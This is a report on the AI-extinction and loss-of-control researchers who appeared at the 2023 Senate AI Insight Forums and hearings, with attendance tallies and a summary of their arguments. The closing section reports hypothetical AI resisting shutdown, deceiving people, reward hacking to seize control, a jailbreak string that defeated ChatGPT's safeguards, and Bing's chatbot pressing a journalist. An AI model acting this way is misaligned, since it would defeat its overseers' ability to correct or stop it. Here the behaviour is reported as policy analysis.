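# Catastrophic-Risk Voices in the 2023 Senate AI Insight Forums and Congressional Hearings

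## How Congress gathered evidence on AI in 2023

In 2023 the United States Congress gathered evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) through public hearings and closed forums. At the hearings, invited witnesses testified and answered committee members' questions on the record. Between September 13 and December 6, a group of four senators led by Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, also hosted nine closed sessions called AI Insight Forums. Most speakers at the hearings and forums focused on jobs, elections, copyright, discrimination, military uses or American competitiveness. A small number of researchers and advocates warned that advanced AI could cause mass death, even human extinction, or could escape human control. Several of them asked Congress to require developers to obtain a license, or prove safety, before releasing the most capable systems.

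Philosophers and computer scientists had written about such dangers for years, but the public became more familiar with the technology after November 2022, when the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary conversation. OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free "research preview" and warned that it sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers." Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, reported an estimate by the bank UBS that it had 100 million monthly users by January, two months after launch, faster growth than any earlier consumer application. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023.

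### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and its president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, so that any system that met them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." The letter also asked policymakers for regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing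 power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. Researchers asked Congress for several of these measures later in the year.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures when the letter became news on March 29, and by May 5 the institute had 27,565. News coverage focused on Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The scientists who signed included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI.

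Several of the signers appeared in Congress within months. The New York University psychologist Gary Marcus testified in May. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record on the website Tech Policy Press, lists Musk at the first forum, Tegmark at the second, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu at the third, and Bengio and Russell at the eighth. A person could have signed the letter over any of its concerns, which range from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "loss of control of our civilization," so the signatures do not show that they all expected extinction.

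On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, released the second document, a narrower statement one sentence long. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, along with the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader of Meta signed. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

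According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a short preamble to the one-sentence May statement explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. Unlike the March letter, which asked companies to stop work, the statement did not call for a pause, a regulator or a law, which may be why the heads of companies at the frontier of the field could sign it. Because the statement was so short, a signature is weak evidence of what the signer wanted Congress to do or how likely the signer thought extinction was.

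### The vocabulary of the debate

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. Many sources instead use "existential risk", a wider term that also covers a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend.

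The three ideas often appear as steps in one argument. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the safety of smarter-than-human AI. He argued that nobody is close to solving alignment, that building smarter-than-human systems without solving it would lead to loss of control, and that the most likely result would be extinction. Many participants accepted one step but rejected the next.

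A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not count as one now. Licensing means requiring developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. Bourgon, for example, wanted a new federal office with the power to license frontier development.

### How a committee hearing works

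Congress already had a procedure for hearing from such people. The Congressional Research Service's set of guides, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), describes the steps in the Senate. Committee staff write a memorandum on the need for a hearing, its scope, possible witnesses and political considerations. The chair approves it, and members get at least a week's notice.

Nobody can testify without an invitation. Staff identify candidates and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter. The minority party has a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings if most of its members on the committee ask. According to the Congressional Research Service, members seldom invoke this right formally, because the two sides usually agree on the list. Committees generally try to cover a range of views, though they are free to present only one. They can also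 subpoena a reluctant witness, but most people accept an invitation because they see it as a chance to publicize their views. For someone with an unfamiliar argument, the hard part is therefore persuading a chair or staff member to invite them.

Witnesses must submit written testimony at least a day ahead, and committees seldom limit its length. At the hearing, each witness on a panel gives a brief summary, and questions begin after all of them have finished. According to the Congressional Research Service, senators commonly take turns by party and seniority, or by order of arrival, and some committees allow each senator five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a chance. Staff often draft the questions. Senators can also send written questions afterwards, which the witness answers in writing. Witnesses therefore have room to lay out a many-step argument in their written testimony,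 but senators choose the topics of the spoken exchange.

Hearings are open to the public unless the committee votes to close them for a reason listed in the Senate's rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the U.S. Senate* (2010) explains. The committee must post a transcript or recording of an open hearing online within 21 business days. It usually prints a volume later, which can include written testimony, answers to follow-up questions and letters from people who did not appear.

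The best-known AI hearing of the year took place on May 16, two weeks before the extinction statement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law heard three witnesses: Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Hendrix (2023) posted a rush transcript, *Transcript*, the same day and told readers to check quotations against the video. The official volume, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.*, came out in 2024.

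On July 25, the subcommittee held a second AI hearing, on principles for regulation. By then the full Judiciary Committee had held five AI hearings that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). Blumenthal and Hawley held another hearing on September 12, one day before the first Insight Forum.

### Schumer's framework and the nine forums

Schumer thought hearings were necessary but too slow. In a June 21 speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*), he said that Congress had little legislative history to work from and that experts were not even sure which questions lawmakers should ask. He argued that opening statements followed by five-minute turns on unrelated issues would not produce the right policies in time: "By the time we act,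 AI will have evolved into something new." He proposed putting developers, scientists, advocates, workers and security specialists in one room and having them argue. Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills.

The same speech introduced the SAFE Innovation Framework, Schumer's list of what legislation should achieve. In the one-page version Schumer gave it five objectives:

- Security covers national security and also the economic security of workers who might lose their jobs.
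- Accountability covers misinformation, bias, copyright and liability.
- Foundations asks that AI systems "align with our democratic values," protects elections, and aims to stop the Chinese government from writing the rules for the technology.
- Explain concerns the information that government and the public need about AI systems.
- Innovation means support for American leadership in the technology, and in the speech Schumer called it the "north star" of the whole effort.

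The five objectives do not mention extinction or loss of control. "Align" here means agreement with democratic values, not the technical problem Bourgon described. Schumer's speech went a little further than the one-page text. He named "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" among the dangers of AI, and "guarding against doomsday scenarios" was one of ten subjects he planned for the forums.

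His three co-hosts were Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The four published a roadmap in May 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. In it, they gave another reason for going outside the committees: AI did not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction. They began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last one classified, and then held the forums.

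| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Inaugural forum |
| 2 | October 24 | Supporting US innovation in AI |
| 3 | November 1 | AI and the workforce |
| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses of AI |
| 5 | November 8 | Elections and democracy |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright |
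| 8 | December 6 | Safeguarding against AI risks |
| 9 | December 6 | National security |

Catastrophic risk came up in other sessions, but only the eighth forum was devoted to it. In June, Schumer had grouped alignment with transparency and explainability. By December, alignment had moved to the eighth forum, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." When the hosts looked back in 2024, they used the milder name shown in the table.

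### Inside a forum

The hosts wanted each guest list to mix companies that build or use AI with academics, unions, civil-rights groups and think tanks. More than 150 experts took part over the series. Before the eighth forum, participants submitted written statements of up to five pages, according to Bourgon. The hosts invited all their Senate colleagues and relevant staff. They excluded the press and the public, which drew criticism from inside and outside the Senate.

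At the forums, the host senators moderated while the experts talked to one another. Schumer had said in July that the guests would try to reach some consensus "while senators and our staffs and others just listen," according to VentureBeat. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he repeated that the legislators' job was to "listen and learn." Miller recorded that senators in the audience at that first session could not ask questions.

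The forum format let experts answer each other directly, which is difficult in the five-minute turns of a hearing, but it gave each of them little time. The eighth forum set aside one hour for risks and one for solutions. Its seventeen participants would have had about seven minutes each even if no senator had spoken.

### What each format lets an outsider know

Hearing transcripts show a witness's exact words, which senator asked each question, and what happened when the senator pressed. Readers cannot check these details for the forums because the hosts published no transcripts.

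The first surviving records are the prepared statements. The Office of Senator Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* collects those from the session on catastrophic risk. For most participants, the written statement is the only first-hand record of their position. It is good evidence of what they wanted senators to read, but they wrote it before anyone in the room had objected, so it cannot show whether their argument held up or whether they conceded anything.

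The hosts' remarks fill part of the gap, from their point of view. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*, Schumer said after the first forum that he had asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone had raised a hand. The question was broad enough that supporters of licensing and supporters of light voluntary standards could both say yes. Schumer also mentioned "doomsday scenarios" that participants had presented, but did not say who presented them or what they were.

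The rest comes from participants' memories, in interviews with reporters such as Miller or in their own posts. These accounts tend to favor the participant's own remarks. Bourgon's post, for example, gives his central point, that "upcoming general AI systems are different," but nobody's reply to it. Before the series began, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who later attended the second forum, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct when they are not limited to public talking points, but that "there's no accountability for what's said."

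## Who was invited, who was not, and how the guest lists were criticized

The hosts published the names of forum attendees but no transcripts. Anyone can use those names and the witness panels at hearings to count how many seats went to people who warned of catastrophe and to see who appeared alongside them.

This report counts as a catastrophic-risk participant any researcher or advocate who did not work for an AI developer and whose main message was that advanced AI could cause mass death or the loss of human control. Signing an open letter or statement in spring 2023 does not qualify someone by itself. Acemoglu, for example, signed the pause letter but attended the workforce forum as an economist who studies jobs.

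### The participants and the company they kept

Five people meet the definition, and they made seven appearances between them:

| Date in 2023 | Session | Participant | Affiliation | Others in the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing | Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | Russell; Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| July 25 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing | Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | Bengio; Amodei |
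| September 13 | Forum 1 | Tristan Harris | Center for Humane Technology | Heads of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft; union and civil-rights leaders |
| October 24 | Forum 2 | Max Tegmark | Future of Life Institute | Investors Marc Andreessen and John Doerr; the NAACP |
| December 6 | Forum 8 | Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | Scientists from Anthropic and OpenAI; investors Andrew Ng and Martin Casado |
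| December 6 | Forum 8 | Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley | As above |
| December 6 | Forum 8 | Malo Bourgon | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | As above |

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell made up a larger share of the panel at the July hearing than at any forum. They were two of the three witnesses, and the third, Dario Amodei, had signed the extinction statement in May.

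Harris fits the definition least well. His nonprofit, the Center for Humane Technology, became known for criticizing social media, and it objects to many effects of AI besides catastrophe. He counts because in 2023 he publicly warned that companies were racing to release systems they could not control. In the nonprofit's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), Harris and his cofounder Aza Raskin describe criticizing Meta's language model in front of the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

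Tegmark perhaps had the least sympathetic fellow guests. Andreessen, who attended the second forum with him, had published a "techno-optimist manifesto" a week earlier that, in Miller's words, "appeared to equate AI regulation with murder." Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who worked on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also attended. They favored regulation, as Tegmark did, but mainly to protect people from discrimination and other present harms.

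Mackenzie Arnold, who attended the sixth forum, on privacy and liability, is best treated as a borderline case. Arnold was head of strategy at the Legal Priorities Project, a research group with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risk. But the argument Miller reports from Arnold's written statement concerns Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Arnold wrote that generative AI creates its own content and so should not have that protection. A person could hold this view without any opinion on extinction, and what someone argues is stronger evidence of their main message than their employer's interests are.

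Jason Matheny, the president of the policy research organization RAND, and his colleague Jeff Alstott both testified to Congress in 2023, but neither attended a forum. They are also borderline examples of catastrophic-risk voices, because they spoke mainly as national-security specialists, including on the use of AI to make weapons.

There is no single list of hearing witnesses to compare with the forum lists. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) reported around a dozen Senate hearings on AI alone by mid-September, and several committees held them. The two hearing appearances are therefore a minimum, and percentages are meaningful only for the forums.

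### AI companies that gave similar warnings

Some people from AI companies also talked about extreme risks. They belong in a separate count because they worked for firms that would profit from the technology and would have to obey any rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's new company xAI are the clearest examples:

| Date in 2023 | Session | Participant | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing | Sam Altman | OpenAI |
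| July 25 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing | Dario Amodei | Anthropic |
| September 13 | Forum 1 | Sam Altman | OpenAI |
| September 13 | Forum 1 | Jack Clark | Anthropic |
| September 13 | Forum 1 | Elon Musk | xAI (listed under X and Tesla) |
| December 6 | Forum 8 | Jared Kaplan | Anthropic |
| December 6 | Forum 8 | Aleksander Madry | OpenAI |

Many other AI companies took part. According to VentureBeat, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, testified to the House Science Committee in June. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on September 12. Google sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to the first forum. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had signed the extinction statement, did not attend any of the forums.

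Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, cite an anonymous attendee who said that Musk and Eric Schmidt raised existential risks at the first forum. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, no longer worked for an AI developer but chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness and security. At the ninth forum, according to Miller's sources, he pressed for more government money to speed up military uses of AI. He too is a borderline case, because extinction was one of his subjects but not his main one.

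### Reconciling the attendance lists

Miller counted 108 attendees after six forums and 127 after seven. The eighth forum had 17 and the ninth had 21, for a total of 165. Fortune (2023) also reported 165 guests, but the appendix to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's 2024 roadmap contains 174 entries.

The whole difference comes from the first forum, which has 22 names on the list announced beforehand and 31 in the appendix. Each of the nine extra people came from an organization that already had someone on the shorter list. Nick Clegg joined Zuckerberg from Meta, for instance, and Brad Smith joined Satya Nadella from Microsoft. The likely reason is that Schumer was asking guests who would miss the afternoon session to have a high-ranking deputy present, as Axios reported the day before the forum. Raskin is one of the nine, although the Center for Humane Technology describes both him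 and Harris as invited speakers.

The lists all name Clark as a participant in the first forum. *Bill Gates, CEOs of IBM and Palantir to Join Schumer's AI Forum* (Edgerton, 2023) reported that Schumer's press office named him in August. That announcement shows only that the organizers expected him, but Axios (2024) published a photograph of him arriving at a Senate AI forum that September, and the roadmap's appendix includes him.

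*Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, a page published by Senator Schumer's office, lists 18 participants instead of 21 and omits Tegmark. The page collects written statements, so it is an unreliable record of attendance. Miller and the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group both say Tegmark attended, and the roadmap links to his statement. The office's page for the eighth forum also omits two of the 17 attendees.

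In two other cases, the lists name different people from the same organization. For the Service Employees International Union at the fourth forum, Miller lists Janelle Jones and the roadmap lists Alvin Velazquez. For the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group at the sixth forum, Miller lists Linda Lipsen and the roadmap lists Sean Domnick. Neither discrepancy changes any group's share.

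The 165 attendances represent 161 people, because Schmidt, Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's technology institute each came twice.

### What share of the seats they had

Five of 165 attendances is 3.0 percent. Adding Arnold makes six, or 3.6 percent. Adding two more borderline people, Schmidt for the first forum and Rocco Casagrande for the eighth, makes eight. Casagrande's consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, specialized in biological safety and security. If the five attendances from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also count, the total is 13.

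| Group | Attendances | Share of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk participants | 5 | 3.0% |
| With Arnold | 6 | 3.6% |
| With Arnold, Casagrande and Schmidt | 8 | 4.8% |
| With those three and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 13 | 7.9% |
| Civil-rights groups, narrow count | 10 | 6.1% |
| Civil-rights groups, broad count | 16 | 9.7% |
| Labor unions | 16 | 9.7% |
| Companies, investors and trade associations | 70 | 42.4% |

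Using the roadmap's longer list hardly changes the result. Raskin would be counted along with Harris, making six of 174, or 3.4 percent. Counting Arnold as well would make seven, or 4.0 percent.

Deciding who belongs in the comparison groups also takes some judgment. Miller counted 13 union attendances in the first seven forums, but the guest lists show 14. Miller may have left out Ballantyne, whose institute belongs to a union federation but is not itself a union. Excluding both of her appearances would reduce the union total from 16 to 14.

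The narrow civil-rights count covers one attendance each by UnidosUS, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the NAACP, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the National Urban League, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, the Anti-Defamation League, Color of Change and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The broad count adds two attendances each by the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one each by the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies and AI For the People.

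Miller counted 44 industry attendances in the first six forums. Companies, investors and trade associations had ten more at the seventh, six at the eighth and ten at the ninth, bringing the total to 70. Adding Casagrande's firm, Schmidt, and Michèle Flournoy, whose consulting firm was at the ninth forum, would raise industry's share to 44 percent. Industry had at least five times as many seats as the people warning of catastrophe, however the borderline cases are treated, and 14 times as many on the strictest count.

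A small overall share is partly to be expected, since only one of the nine forums was about catastrophic risk. Bengio, Russell and Bourgon had three of the 17 seats at that forum, or 18 percent. Adding Kaplan and Madry brings the share to 29 percent, and adding Casagrande brings it to 35 percent. Unions had a stronger position at the forum closest to their own concerns, with five of the 15 seats.

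The difference is larger in the other sessions. Unions had 11 of the 150 seats outside the workforce forum, while catastrophic-risk participants had two of the 148 outside the eighth forum. No catastrophic-risk participant attended the forums on high-impact uses, elections, transparency or national security, and only Arnold attended the one on liability. Three of the group's five attendances were on the last day of the series. The national security forum, held the same day, included nobody who considered losing control of AI a national security matter.

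### The safety groups that were missing

The roadmap's appendix does not list the Center for AI Safety or the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group founded in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's absence is more surprising, because it had organized the extinction statement that made the issue front-page news. Neither its director, Dan Hendrycks, nor Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known scientist who signed the statement, is on the list. The appendix records only attendance, so it does not show whether the hosts did not invite them or they declined.

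The Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy both worked from outside the forums. The Center for AI Safety (2023) covered the first forum in a newsletter issue that also explained Blumenthal and Hawley's regulatory framework, proposals for a federal agency, bills on deepfakes, and state laws on AI surveillance. The Center for AI Policy drafted legislation and released a model bill in April 2024.

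### How the hosts chose their guests

Schumer's office announced the guest lists, sometimes giving them to a single outlet first, as it did with Axios (2023) for the second forum. According to VentureBeat, Schumer said in July that most leaders of the AI industry "and some of the skeptics" had agreed to attend the opening session.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted a mix of guests at each forum but did not treat safety research as a separate category, so people like Bourgon and Tegmark had to compete for the seats available to academics and nonprofits. The roadmap does not explain who proposed names or how the four senators chose between candidates in the same category.

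In the Washington Examiner, Todd Young, one of the hosts, challenged critics of the first list to name the people they would add. Several groups had already done so. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights organization, told Axios that it wanted more Black, brown, disabled and queer human-rights organizations. More than 70 artists who use generative AI had signed a letter to Schumer organized by Creative Commons. According to Miller, the writer and director Justine Bateman pointed out after the second forum that only one of the 43 guests so far was an artist. These critics were asking for more people affected by AI in use, rather than more researchers who worried about extinction.

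### The objection to closed doors

Complaints about secrecy began before the first forum. In June, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses national AI policies, wrote to Schumer to object to the private briefings that senators had already received. According to VentureBeat, the center argued that senators should put any risks they had identified in AI systems on the public record.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and a member of Schumer's leadership team, became the most prominent critic. She told the Washington Examiner that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby for rules that protected their near-monopolies, they could do it in public. The Senate already had a procedure for questioning them, she said. "It's called a hearing." After the session she complained to Raw Story, "I'm a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions." Miller noted that some journalists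 asked how anyone could hold participants accountable for a private meeting, while others dismissed it as "scripted political theater."

Josh Hawley refused to attend, telling Jalonick and O'Brien that the event was a "giant cocktail party for big tech." He could point to public hearings as an alternative, since he was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that had questioned Bengio and Russell at one seven weeks earlier.

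The hosts and some colleagues defended the format. Schumer said that senators needed expert help with such a technical subject. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) reported that he compared the forums to the process behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American semiconductor manufacturing. Young told VentureBeat that committees would stay "in the driver's seat" on legislation. Bernie Sanders, who often attacks large corporations, saw no problem with the arrangement. Ted Cruz called Warren's objection odd and told the Washington Examiner that Congress should hear from everyone involved and then make up its own mind.

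Blumenthal took a middle position, telling the same paper that he met executives in private, including Brad Smith, but had also brought the leaders of Microsoft and OpenAI before his subcommittee. His example weakens the claim that Congress had to choose between frank conversation and public questioning.

After the first forum, Schumer praised the participants for talking to each other "unvarnished," according to the Senate Democrats' transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. There is little evidence that privacy made the executives more candid. Jalonick and O'Brien reported that each guest had three minutes to speak on a chosen topic. According to their anonymous source, Zuckerberg raised the choice between closed and open-source models, and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed licensing. Both were defending their companies' known positions. Confino observed that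 the executives' recommendations to reporters largely matched their companies' interests. Warren's criticism therefore seems fair for the first session, where famous people could repeat a public position without facing questions. It is less persuasive for the later forums, where participants had more chance to challenge each other.

### The objection to the executives

Critics also complained that the wrong people were invited. Miller calculated that around 60 percent of the guests at the first forum were public figures from high-profile technology companies. Confino reported that Hawley called the forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age." Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared it to legislators trying to solve alcohol problems by meeting beer distributors, according to Communications Daily's *Schumer’s AI Forum Divides Republicans* (2023). Graham and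 Marco Rubio, another Republican, did not attend.

AI specialists outside the Senate objected too. *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023) quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who wrote that the invited guests were the group to assemble "when your staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities." Triveni Gandhi of the software company Dataiku worried that Congress would favor established firms if it heard only from "goliaths."

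Schumer answered in a Senate speech that the group included ethicists and representatives of labor, civil rights, academia and defense, and he promised that the series would be "above all, balanced," as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported. Mike Rounds, another host, said the executives competed with one another and disagreed. The other guests included the heads of the AFL-CIO and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Both had large constituencies and views of their own, which counts against Hawley's view that the non-executives were there to improve appearances.

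Industry made up a smaller share of later guest lists, at least for a while. According to Miller, four of the 15 guests at the workforce forum came from the technology industry and five came from unions. The fourth forum had seven industry guests out of 16. One of them, Hoan Ton-That of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, drew new criticism, and several people in the room said he got a notable amount of time to speak. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who attended that forum, told Miller she was unhappy that the first session, probably the most visible, had not been balanced, but glad that later ones had "more diverse voices."

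The change did not last to the end of the series. Russell told Miller he was "a little surprised" that the senators had invited people with a vested interest in denying extreme risk to the eighth forum, which was about extreme risk. Miller judged the ninth forum perhaps the least balanced of all. Technology and defense companies dominated its 21 seats, and the only counterweights were the ACLU, the Brennan Center and one union.

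## The safety researchers' case: losing control of advanced AI

Bengio, Russell, Bourgon and Tegmark each gave senators a written case for worrying about loss of control, and Harris made a shorter version of it to reporters. Put together, their texts make an argument with five steps:

1. Developers may soon build AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work.
2. Nobody understands how the trained networks inside these systems produce their behavior.
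3. Nobody can reliably give such a system the goals its developers intend.
4. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reasons to resist correction or shutdown.
5. If it resisted successfully, people could lose control for good, and might all die.

Bourgon's statement follows this order most closely. Bengio and Russell treated every step as a serious possibility but were less definite about the last one.

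In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, his text for the December 6 forum, Russell (2023) wrote that "competence is the problem," as it is for a chess player who loses to a better program. The argument does not require a machine to become conscious or to hate anyone, and Russell blamed films for spreading the idea that consciousness is the danger.

### How soon AI might match people

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for the July 25 hearing, Bengio (2023) wrote that he used to expect human-level AI to take between a few decades and a century. ChatGPT and similar systems changed his mind, and he now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. The short end worried him most, because he doubted that scientists and regulators could be ready in five years. He attributed the same range to his fellow Turing Award winners, Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hinton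 thought researchers probably had all the necessary ingredients, while Bengio and LeCun thought machines still lacked some aspects of reasoning. *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), prepared for the December forum, extended the upper end of the range to "a few decades."

Bourgon warned that technical progress is notoriously difficult to forecast, but reported that a growing number of researchers expected human-level systems within a decade. He argued that progress would not stop there. Once researchers automate a task such as chess, he wrote, machines usually pass the best humans quickly and stay ahead. He expected the same with scientific research, persuasion, and planning how to gain power. Bengio argued that hardware gives machines an advantage over people, because programs can copy themselves between computers and learn from many sources at once. He said ChatGPT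 had absorbed more text in a few months than a person could read in tens of thousands of lifetimes.

In his written testimony, published by his Berkeley center as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell wrote that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant respect. Language models had no memory beyond the text in front of them, could not deliberate at length before answering, and still failed at adding long numbers. He listed three missing breakthroughs: a consistent internal model of the world, a way to accumulate knowledge, and planning over long periods.

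Russell argued for preparing early because no one can predict when a breakthrough will come, and he thought it better to have time to spare than to be late. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine," and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell's argument does not depend on AGI being close.

### Grown, not built

Russell explained that for most of the field's history, AI researchers designed each component of a system and could usually predict what a change would do. In deep learning, developers instead start with a network of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and a training process repeatedly makes small changes to them until the network performs well on a large body of data. Even with access to these numbers, nobody can explain in general why they produce a particular answer.

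Bourgon compared this to "growing" an AI instead of building one. He quoted Hinton, who had said on television that researchers designed only the learning algorithm, which is a bit like designing the principle of evolution. Nobody designs the complicated network that results. Tegmark runs a research group at MIT that tries to explain what happens inside such networks, work known as mechanistic interpretability. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) praised his students' progress but wrote that much work remained before anyone could reliably predict even current systems.

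This matters for safety because developers who cannot read a system's goals have to infer them from its behavior, and good behavior in familiar situations may not carry over to new ones. Russell gave an example from his own laboratory. Programs that play the board game Go were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, yet his group found that an average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not trouble a human opponent.

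### How a system could end up with the wrong goals

Russell used the name "King Midas problem" for an AI system that pursues a fixed objective its designers specified badly. In the Greek legend, Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. Russell's real-world example was the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies set it to maximize clicks, and in his account it learned to manipulate users and polarize societies, because it is easier to keep predictable people clicking. He acknowledged in his July testimony that this account rested on theory and simulations. The platforms had not let outsiders run the large experiments that would test it.

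Bengio explained the same difficulty to lawmakers by comparing setting a goal for an AI system to writing a contract. A company that hires a supplier cannot list every circumstance that might arise, so the supplier can follow the letter of the agreement while defeating its purpose. Similarly, an AI system might do only what its designers specified, even if it understood what they meant.

Russell also worried about language models because their developers had trained them to imitate human writing. People write to persuade, to sell or to win affection, and a model that learns to imitate them may pick up those purposes. He pointed to the Bing chatbot that told the journalist Kevin Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, returning to the subject each time Roose changed it. Russell did not claim to know what had happened inside the model, and he complained that nobody had a way to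 find out.

In December Bengio described three routes by which an autonomous system could acquire harmful goals:

- **Deliberate instruction.** Someone tells a powerful system to put its own survival first. Bengio noted that some AI researchers had publicly welcomed the replacement of humanity by machines, and he thought that acting on such a wish should be a crime.
- **Failed safeguards.** Developers try to build in good goals and safety limits, but the limits do not hold. Researchers had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any question, including how to build weapons.
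- **Reward as the goal.** Developers reward good behavior during training, and the system comes to pursue the reward itself. A capable enough system might then take control from its operators so that it could reward itself.

Bengio called the last of these "reward hacking." Researchers also use that phrase for milder behavior, such as a program exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored, so evidence of the milder kind does not establish that the takeover he had in mind would happen. Deliberate instruction, by contrast, requires no technical failure, so better alignment would not prevent it and could even help the person giving the order.

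### Why it might resist, and how people might hand over control anyway

Bengio said in July that an AI with almost any goal may conclude that it cannot reach that goal if someone turns it off. It could then resist shutdown to achieve the goal its users gave it, even if it does not value its own life. Russell added that a more intelligent system could also acquire resources, prevent interference and deceive people about its intentions to achieve its original objective.

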